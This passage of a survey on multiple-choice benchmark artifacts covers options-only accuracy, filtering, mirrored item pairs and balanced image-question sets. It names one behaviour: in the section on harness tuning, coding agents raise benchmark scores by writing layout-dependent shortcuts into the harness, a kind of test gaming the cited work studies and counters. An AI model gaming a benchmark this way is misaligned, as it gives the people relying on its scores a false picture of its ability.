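Subtracting $h$ from the model's score gives the excess, the part that depends on what the options say. Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of the items, which by itself would earn 28.7%. It scored 29.2%, so its excess is only half a point. The table gives these figures for seven models, in per cent and percentage points:

| Model | Score without the question | Habit alone | Excess |
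|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

Without the correction, Llama would appear to get more information from the options than DeepSeek V4 Pro does. Ovcharov tested 18 models besides Haiku, and only the first four in the table had an excess above 3.1 points.

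Another check removes the effect of the habit by placing the key in each of the four positions in turn, which Ovcharov did for 400 of the remaining items. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the key in position $j$ is $q_j$. The four values of $q_j$ add up to 1, so its average accuracy is exactly 25%, however strongly it favors some positions. Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time with the key at A and 65.0% with the key at D, and averaged 35.7% across the four positions. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2%.

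The exam has been public since July 2024, so the stronger models may have seen it in training. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one distractor and asking models to supply it. The examiners made up the distractors' wording, so a model can't work it out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden distractor almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But when the question was removed, neither model did better on the items whose distractors it could reproduce than on the others, so memory probably doesn't explain most of their excess. It would have been useful to run the same check on GPT-5.6, which has the largest excess.

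The filter did find items that are also easy for other models. On a sample of 200 deleted items, 11 of 12 other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% without the questions. But the filter missed many more items that GPT-5.6 could solve.

Ovcharov acknowledges that this result comes from one exam and one filtering model. Haiku was also far weaker than GPT-5.6, which would probably have filtered out thousands more items. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller benchmark. Even then, the filtering might not be enough for later models.

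It is also unclear how much of the excess comes from accidents of wording. A model that knows Ukrainian law can recognise a false legal statement, and Ovcharov did not give lawyers the same test. Mirroring wouldn't be an easy alternative here, because nobody could write a stem about the Civil Code that makes "Perform various everyday transactions" the correct answer.

### Using correct answers from other items

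One repair is to replace false distractors with true ones. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 items with the correct answers to other questions from the same field of law, matched by type and length. Sonnet 4.6's score without the questions fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its score with the questions fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

A score well below 25% means that the options still carry information about the key. But with four options, someone who avoided Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three would be right only 27.7% of the time. Ovcharov therefore goes too far in saying that inverting the model's choices makes the new set as exploitable as the old one. A model trained on such items could still learn to do better than 27.7%.

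The cue comes from how an item's options relate to each other. When Ovcharov chose the borrowed answers for their similarity to the question, they resembled one another and the key stood out. Choosing them for their similarity to the key reversed the pattern. None of the selection rules Ovcharov tried brought the score to 25%.

Borrowing answers makes keys and distractors alike across the whole set, because every option is the right answer to some question. This is weaker than making them alike within each pair, as a made-up set with two options per item shows:

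| Item | Words in the key | Words in the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

The keys have 5, 6, 7 and 8 words, and so do the distractors, so the length of a single option doesn't indicate whether it is correct. But the longer option is the key in three of the four items, so a program that always picks the longer option scores 75%. Adding a mirrored item for each one gives four more items, and the longer option is the key in only one of them. The program's score over all eight items is then 50%.

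The same weakness affects Story Cloze 1.5, in which Sharma and colleagues tried to make word frequencies similar in right and wrong endings overall. Even if they had matched every frequency exactly, a model could still have compared the two endings of each story.

### Changing the format

Some exams avoid the problem by putting all the content in the stem. LEXam is a benchmark built from Swiss university law exams. In its 1,655 four-option items, the stem lists numbered statements, and the options, which are at most 33 characters long, only refer to them, as in "i and iii". Ovcharov gave the options alone to GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance. With the full items, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%.

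Ovcharov concludes that this format is immune to the problem, which is true of the options but perhaps not of the whole item. The numbered statements are legal claims, like the options in the Ukrainian exam, and their wording may still suggest which ones are true. An options-only test can't detect this because it hides the statements with the rest of the stem. A stricter test would show the statements and hide only the question about them.

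The format also doesn't suit every subject. A COPA item rewritten this way would list the two causes in the stem and offer "i" and "ii" as options, which would only move the giveaway words into the stem.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) instead reduces the number of options to two per question, so that neither is the odd one out. In the benchmark's older multiple-choice versions, which had several wrong answers per question, a model may have been able to inflate its score by picking the option that differed from the rest.

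*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* compares scores on the two-option version with scores on a version with more options, to test whether extra options help models narrow down the answer. Nearly all models did better with two options, which Evans and colleagues interpret as a sign that extra options give no clear advantage. This is weak evidence, because random guessing also scores higher with two options (50%) than with several.

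The revision also leaves differences in wording between the two remaining answers, and Qwen3-4B still scored 83% when shown only the answers. Mirroring would remove this advantage, but many of the wrong answers are false statements that no question would make true.

Chandak and colleagues, who ran the test with Qwen3-4B, recommend removing the options. In their method, answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then decides whether this answer means the same thing as a reference answer. They found that the second model's decisions agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, while multiple-choice results agreed with the graders much less.

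If the answer options are removed, a model can't use their wording or rule out bad ones, but the test then needs a reliable grader and questions with one clear answer. COPA's question about why a woman hummed to herself works only because the options limit the choice to two. Without them, she might be cheerful, bored or trying to remember a song.

### Repairs that add new flaws

A repair can remove one flaw and add another. To measure this, Balepur and colleagues ran *BenchMarker*, their toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice items, on 12 benchmarks. It checks for shortcuts, items that appear online, and violations of 19 rules for writing exam questions, such as having one right answer and plausible distractors. They found 47% of the sampled TruthfulQA items online, and every sampled HellaSwag item broke at least two of the writing rules. Benchmarks made from real student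 exams had fewer writing errors but appeared online more often.

MMLU-Pro is the clearest example of a repair that made other flaws more common. It takes questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four options per question, and adds distractors written by language models. Ten models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. But the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the key is "zero" while one of the new distractors is "does not change". Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from models choosing correct answers that are scored as wrong.

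*BenchMarker* found shortcuts in 12% of the items both with and without the added distractors. Language models may also introduce new cues when they write distractors. When Ovcharov had Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 exam items, the model scored 38.1% without seeing the questions, compared with 27.4% on the original versions. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but a benchmark maker can avoid the risk by not testing a model on distractors written by that model or a closely related one.

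Deleting bad items had mixed effects too. Chizhov and colleagues made GoldenSwag by removing faulty items from HellaSwag. The share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with telling differences in length fell from 52% to 43%. However, the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%, and the share with shortcuts rose from 31% to 34%.

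Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to rewrite TruthfulQA items and told them which errors to fix. Rewriting with GPT-5.2 lowered the share of items with at least two writing errors from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had an error that the original lacked. Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B introduced new errors in 68% and 62% of the items.

These figures depend on the judgement of language models. The best single judge agreed with human annotators on writing errors 82% of the time, so a change of two or three points may not reflect a real difference. The increases in MMLU-Pro are proportionally much larger, and the example about atomic numbers shows that at least some of the errors are real.

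Models found the right answer to 83% of the TruthfulQA items from the options alone, but *BenchMarker* counts only 6% as having shortcuts, because in most cases the models also guessed the missing question. The 6% is probably too low, since a model that guesses the question may still have chosen its answer by the wording.

The table shows how models that saw only the options scored before and after each repair, with an arrow between the two scores.

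| Repair | Options-only score | Cost | What it leaves or breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored items (ARCT) | BERT: 67.5% → 50.1% (chance 50%) | A new stem for each item, and people to check it | Shortcuts that combine stem and option; impossible if no stem makes the distractor correct |
| New wrong answers (Story Cloze 1.5) | Simple classifier: 71.5% → 64.4%; BERT-based model: 80.6% → 69.1% (chance 50%) | New stories and endings, and three readers per story | Cues that the makers did not look for |
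| Filtering (Ukrainian exam) | Haiku 4.5: 38.3% → 20.4%; GPT-5.6 after filtering: 51.5% (chance 25%) | A third of the items | Cues that the filtering model misses; can split mirrored pairs |
| Correct answers from other items (Ukrainian exam) | Sonnet 4.6: 38.6% → 16.8% (chance 25%) | Little new writing | Differences between the key and the borrowed answers |
| Options that refer to the stem (LEXam) | GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6: 22.8% (chance 25%) | Questions built around lists of statements | Possible cues in the statements |
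| Two options instead of several (TruthfulQA) | Qwen3-4B after training: 83% (chance 50%) | A higher score from guessing | Differences in wording between the two answers |
| More distractors (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen3-4B after training: 41% (chance 10%) | New distractors, and people to check them | Implausible distractors, and some that are correct |
| Free answers compared with a reference | No options to test | A second model as grader | Grading errors; unsuitable for questions with many good answers |

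## What do balanced sets add for current language models?

BERT and RoBERTa learned which words signal the correct answer by training on items from the benchmark. Researchers usually test current models without such training and put at most a few worked examples in the prompt, which is too few to teach a model which words to prefer. Current models still beat chance when they see only the options, because their general training has given them other ways to find the correct answer. Mirroring also cancels the advantage from these other ways, and from some memorised answers.

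### How reasoning models answer without the question

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 random items each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model saw the answer choices with and without the question, and answered either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. The prompt told the models to use "any strategy necessary".

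Every model scored well above chance when it saw only the answer options. GPT-5, for example, reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. Written reasoning significantly raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. Setting GPT-5 Mini to reason for longer barely improved its options-only score.

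The encouraging prompt accounts for only a little of this success. With a standard prompt, GPT-5 Mini's options-only score on ARC fell from 52.9% to 49.4%. The drops under the standard prompt came mainly from models declining to answer. Adding "I don't know" as an option lowered GPT-5 Mini's score to 48.5%.

On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered without reasoning. Their ordinary scores on that benchmark are therefore poor evidence that they used the question. The gap between their scores with and without the question widened noticeably when they reasoned first.

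To find out how the models chose, Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, from three models on ARC. They found five strategies:

- *Recalling facts.* One model picked the option saying that something needs energy to survive, because this is true of all living things.
- *Ruling out false options.* Another rejected a food chain because rabbits eat plants, not mice.
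- *Looking for patterns.* A model noticed that three of the four options were non-renewable resources.
- *Guessing the question.* A model decided that the missing question was about how to get reliable results, and answered that.
- *Following a superficial cue.* A model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

Only the last strategy needs no knowledge of the subject, and it didn't work well. On ARC, traces with a superficial cue had about half the odds of ending in a correct answer. On MMLU, none of the strategies clearly predicted success or failure.

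When the model guessed a question on ARC, the guess had the same meaning as the original in 83% of successful cases and 9% of unsuccessful ones. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

### Is options-only success a flaw?

Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly from the options alone isn't always a flaw. Students with partial knowledge also rule out options they know to be false, and a model that infers the missing question and answers it has used the knowledge the item was meant to test. An options-only score therefore can't show by itself that a benchmark or a model is faulty. *BenchMarker* relies on the same reasoning.

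How far this argument applies depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Knowing that rabbits eat plants is part of school science, so a science test can reasonably reward it. COPA and ARCT, however, test whether a model can connect an option to a particular event or argument. A model that picks the correct option without seeing the stem has not made that connection, however much it knows.

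The traces are also limited evidence of how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. The models mostly kept the same answer when they reasoned first. Given a trace, GPT-5 identified the option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. When the researchers altered the options of 42 items, for instance by listing the correct answer twice, the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. These checks show that the traces are consistent with the answers, but they don't show that the reasoning in the traces produced them.

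A model might also recognise an item from its training data and present the question it remembers as a guess. None of the guessed questions matched an original word for word, but Balepur and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out memorisation.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it sees the question. In traces for complete items, the models still recalled facts and ruled out options. They also used superficial cues, but usually to check the answer after solving the item.

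### Why guessing the question fails on a mirrored pair

A model that sees only the COPA options "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt" might guess that the question is about a stain or a hole. Both guesses are sensible, and in Balanced COPA each is right for one item of the pair. A model that guesses the question from the options can therefore expect to get only half of the items right, however it chooses between the two guesses.

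The limit applies to all five strategies, because each depends only on the options. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues noticed this pattern and removed it by replacing the engine with a gas stove, but the model then picked the bottle as the odd one out. A second question with the same options and the refrigerator as its answer would have made picking the engine wrong half the time, without anyone having to notice the pattern.

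A researcher using a fully balanced set therefore doesn't have to decide which strategies are legitimate. Guessing the question can't raise the expected score above chance, whether it counts as cheating or as clever reasoning. If a model scores above 50% on a two-option balanced set, by more than luck would explain, it must have used the stem.

This also makes scores easier to interpret. Suppose a model solves a share $k$ of the items by using the stem and answers the rest from the options, with accuracy $c$. Its score is

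$$S = k + (1-k)\,c \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{S-c}{1-c}$$

If $S$ is 85%, then $k$ is 70% when $c$ is 50%, but only 40% when $c$ is 75%. On an ordinary test, $c$ is unknown. An options-only test gives an estimate, but the items a model can't solve may not be typical of the test, and the model may not fall back on the options when it is given a question it can't answer. In a balanced set where the options don't affect which stems the model solves, $c$ is 50%.

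But mirroring also excludes items with plainly false distractors, such as "rabbits eat mice". A balanced science test would therefore depend less on knowing which statements are true and more on knowing which one answers the question.

### Can mirrored items reveal memorised answers?

A model that remembers an item's old key by its options will be right on the original and wrong on a mirrored item it has never seen. The size of the gap shows how much this matters. Suppose a model solves a share $k$ of the pairs, recalls the old key in a further share $m$, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

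$$\text{original: } k + m + \frac{1-k-m}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{mirrored: } k + \frac{1-k-m}{2}$$

The difference is $m$. With $k$ at 60% and $m$ at 30%, the model scores 95% on the originals and 65% on the mirrored items.

A gap alone doesn't prove memorisation, because giveaway words would produce the same result. The mirrored items may also be harder, since Balanced COPA's crowd workers split their votes on them more often, which suggests this. If a model remembers the whole item, including the stem, it would recognise the original but might solve the mirrored item without relying on memory. The gap would then understate how much it had memorised.

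The mirrored items also have to be new to the model. Balanced COPA has been public since 2019, so a current model may have seen both items of each pair with their answers. To test for memorisation today, a researcher would have to write new mirrored stems and keep them private.

The original COPA no longer separates strong models. Llama 2 70B gets a near-perfect score, and Roemmele and Gordon measured 90.2% for Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. BLOOM, the largest of the eleven models they tested at 176 billion parameters, scored 57.6%.

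Two other results suggest that the high COPA scores reflect real ability rather than memorisation. When the eleven models wrote about 1,000 COPA items each, they sometimes copied an example from the prompt but never reproduced another COPA item from memory. The models that scored higher on COPA also agreed more often with the keys of the items they had written themselves, with a rank correlation of 0.97. These results don't settle the matter, because a model can recognise a test item without reproducing it unprompted.

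Scores on the mirrored items would be better evidence. A search found no Balanced COPA results for models from 2025 or 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has compared a current model's scores on the original items with its scores on the newly written mirrored ones. The comparison would take little compute, because it requires no training, only scoring the two halves separately.

### Balancing images as well as questions

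*NaturalBench* (2024), a test for models that answer questions about photographs, is the most direct successor to the mirrored pair. Each group has two images and two questions. Changing either the image or the question changes the answer, so a rule that ignores either one scores 50%. VQA v2 balanced answers only across images. The English part of NaturalBench has 1,900 groups, or 7,600 combinations of image and question.

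The developers used models to do much of the work that people had done for VQA v2:

1. They searched collections of captioned photos for pairs that confused CLIP and similar models, which match images with text. These models gave at least one image in each pair the other's caption.
2. For the first collection, people removed about 800 of 2,000 pairs because one caption fitted both images.
3. ChatGPT read the two captions and wrote questions with opposite answers for the two images.
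4. Two people answered each question for each image, with "unanswerable" as a further choice. The developers kept an item only if both gave the intended answer.

To check the balance, GPT-3.5 was trained on half of the questions and answers without the images. It did no better than guessing on the other half. On six earlier benchmarks, the same training raised its score well above chance, sometimes to the level of a model trained with the images. One of these was MMStar, which had already been filtered to remove questions that language models could answer without the images. In its yes-or-no questions, "yes" was still the right answer three times as often as "no".

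*NaturalBench* reports accuracy on single items, on both images for a question, on both questions for an image, and on all four combinations in a group. The table gives some of the results in per cent. The last column is calculated from single-item accuracy, as if errors were independent:

| | Single items | Both images | Both questions | All four | All four, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
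| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| BLIP-2 (3B) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 90.4 |

BLIP-2 beats guessing on single items but gets all four combinations right less often than a guesser would, because it mostly gives the same answer to a question whichever image it sees. LLaVA-1.5 does the same to a lesser degree. o3's score on whole groups matches what independent errors would produce, so it shows no sign of repeating answers this way, although a mix of easy and hard groups could hide a weak tendency.

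Part of the 37-point gap between o3 and people on whole groups comes from this strict scoring, since the gap on single items is 11 points. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and a search found no scores for 2026 models, so the table may understate what current models can do.

The developers also tested how much of the problem was a preference for certain answers, such as "yes". For each question, they shifted the model's threshold for saying "yes" until it gave different answers for the two images. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly for both images then rose from 65% to 94%. Some of that gain comes from the hint that the answers differ, which would raise a random guesser's score from 25% to 50%. But 94% is far above 50%, so GPT-4o could usually tell which image fitted "yes" better, even when it had said "yes" to both. The adjustment requires knowing which items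 belong together, so it can't improve a model's answers in ordinary use.

### When software learns the benchmark's habits

Even if nobody trains a model on a benchmark, developers may tune the harness, the software that contains the model's instructions, its rules for searching documents and its access to tools. Some developers now have a coding agent rewrite the harness repeatedly to raise a benchmark score. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bad Genius* that the agent can write a shortcut into the harness without changing the model. Testing on new tasks doesn't expose the shortcut if those tasks have the same layout as the benchmark.

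Syn-Ledger measures this with 320 artificial bookkeeping tasks. Each task has a question and twelve documents, two with the figures needed for the answer and ten distractors. The documents differ in five features unrelated to the question: file name, folder depth, rank in the search results, position of the relevant records in the file, and file format.

In the ordinary version, each feature has its convenient value, such as a short file name, in seven eighths of the needed documents but half of the distractors. A document with a short name is therefore needed 26% of the time, and one with a long name 5% of the time.

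In the balanced version, the two needed documents have opposite values for all five features, and each shares its values with five distractors. The values rotate through all 32 possible combinations from task to task. Within each combination, exactly one document in six is needed, the same as in the whole set, so no feature or combination of features helps to find the right documents. Schwartz and Stanovsky warned that balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. The balanced version avoids this problem because the five features are separate from the content of the documents.

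A task counts as solved only if the answer is exactly the right whole number. Zhu and colleagues tested several harnesses with the same language model on 208 tasks, three times each. The table gives four of the results in per cent:

| Harness | Ordinary version | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| Tuned with HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| Tuned with the balanced version available | 83.0 | 32.7 |
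| Tuned with CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 |

HarnessEvolve, an existing tuning method, gained 11.7 points on the ordinary version but only 3.0 on the balanced version, and the smaller gain could be chance. *Bad Genius* proposes another method, CHASE, in which a second agent looks for harmless changes in presentation that wipe out the harness's gains. The harness then has to keep most of its gains under those changes. CHASE gained 23.1 points on the balanced version but less than HarnessEvolve on the ordinary one, so someone who saw only the ordinary scores would have picked the wrong harness.

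Part of the fall from 82% to 15% before any tuning occurred because balancing also made the documents harder to find, not because the harness relied on shortcuts. A harness may open files only six times per task, and each opening shows three records, while reading all twelve documents in full would take 24 openings. In the ordinary version, the needed records are usually near the top of a file that comes early in the search results. Comparing each harness with the untuned one, as Zhu and colleagues do, partly corrects for this difference in difficulty.

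### Limiting how often an answer is right

Some benchmark makers limit how often each answer occurs instead of pairing items. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of spatial imagination, does this. The model receives a photo and a description of an object moving a certain distance, then answers a question about the new scene, such as whether the object is now to the left of a cup. The test with real photos has 1,083 questions made from videos of robots moving things on tables.

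Within each of seven kinds of question, the researchers allowed no single answer to be right more than 55% of the time. They also limited how often left-or-right questions could be answered correctly by assuming that an object ends up on the side it moved towards. In the final set, this assumption is right for 105 of 193 such questions, or 54%. The researchers also tested a language model on every question without the photo. They chose first from the questions it couldn't answer reliably, and used the rest only when those ran out.

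These limits are weaker than mirroring. They stop a model from doing well by always giving the same answer, but they don't pair questions to cancel the cues in their wording. They also leave a shortcut that depends on the photo. The movement changes the answer to 73% of the questions, including all those about whether one object blocks the view of another. Since those have only two options, a model could find the answer for the first photo and give the opposite, without working out the effect of the movement.

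Liu and colleagues score each question separately, but they also ask the same question about a photo taken after the movement. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, got 89.9% right when it had to predict the result and 93.0% when the photo showed it. Claude Fable 5.1, at its lowest setting, scored 85.3% and 90.3%. People averaged 77.2% when they had to predict the result.

At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra seems to have answered some questions as if nothing had moved. In the three kinds of question where the answer changes in some cases and stays the same in others, it was 6.3 points less accurate when the answer changed. This gap almost disappeared when the model saw the later photo. People seem to have made the same mistake, getting 68.5% right when the answer changed and 84% when it didn't.

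In the benchmark's computer-generated scenes, GPT-6 Astra did better when the answer changed, by 8.6 points at the same setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may be biased toward changed answers, since about three quarters of the answers in those scenes change. Mirroring would cancel both biases by pairing each photo and question with two movements, one that changes the answer and one that doesn't. A model that ignored the movement would get exactly one of the two right.
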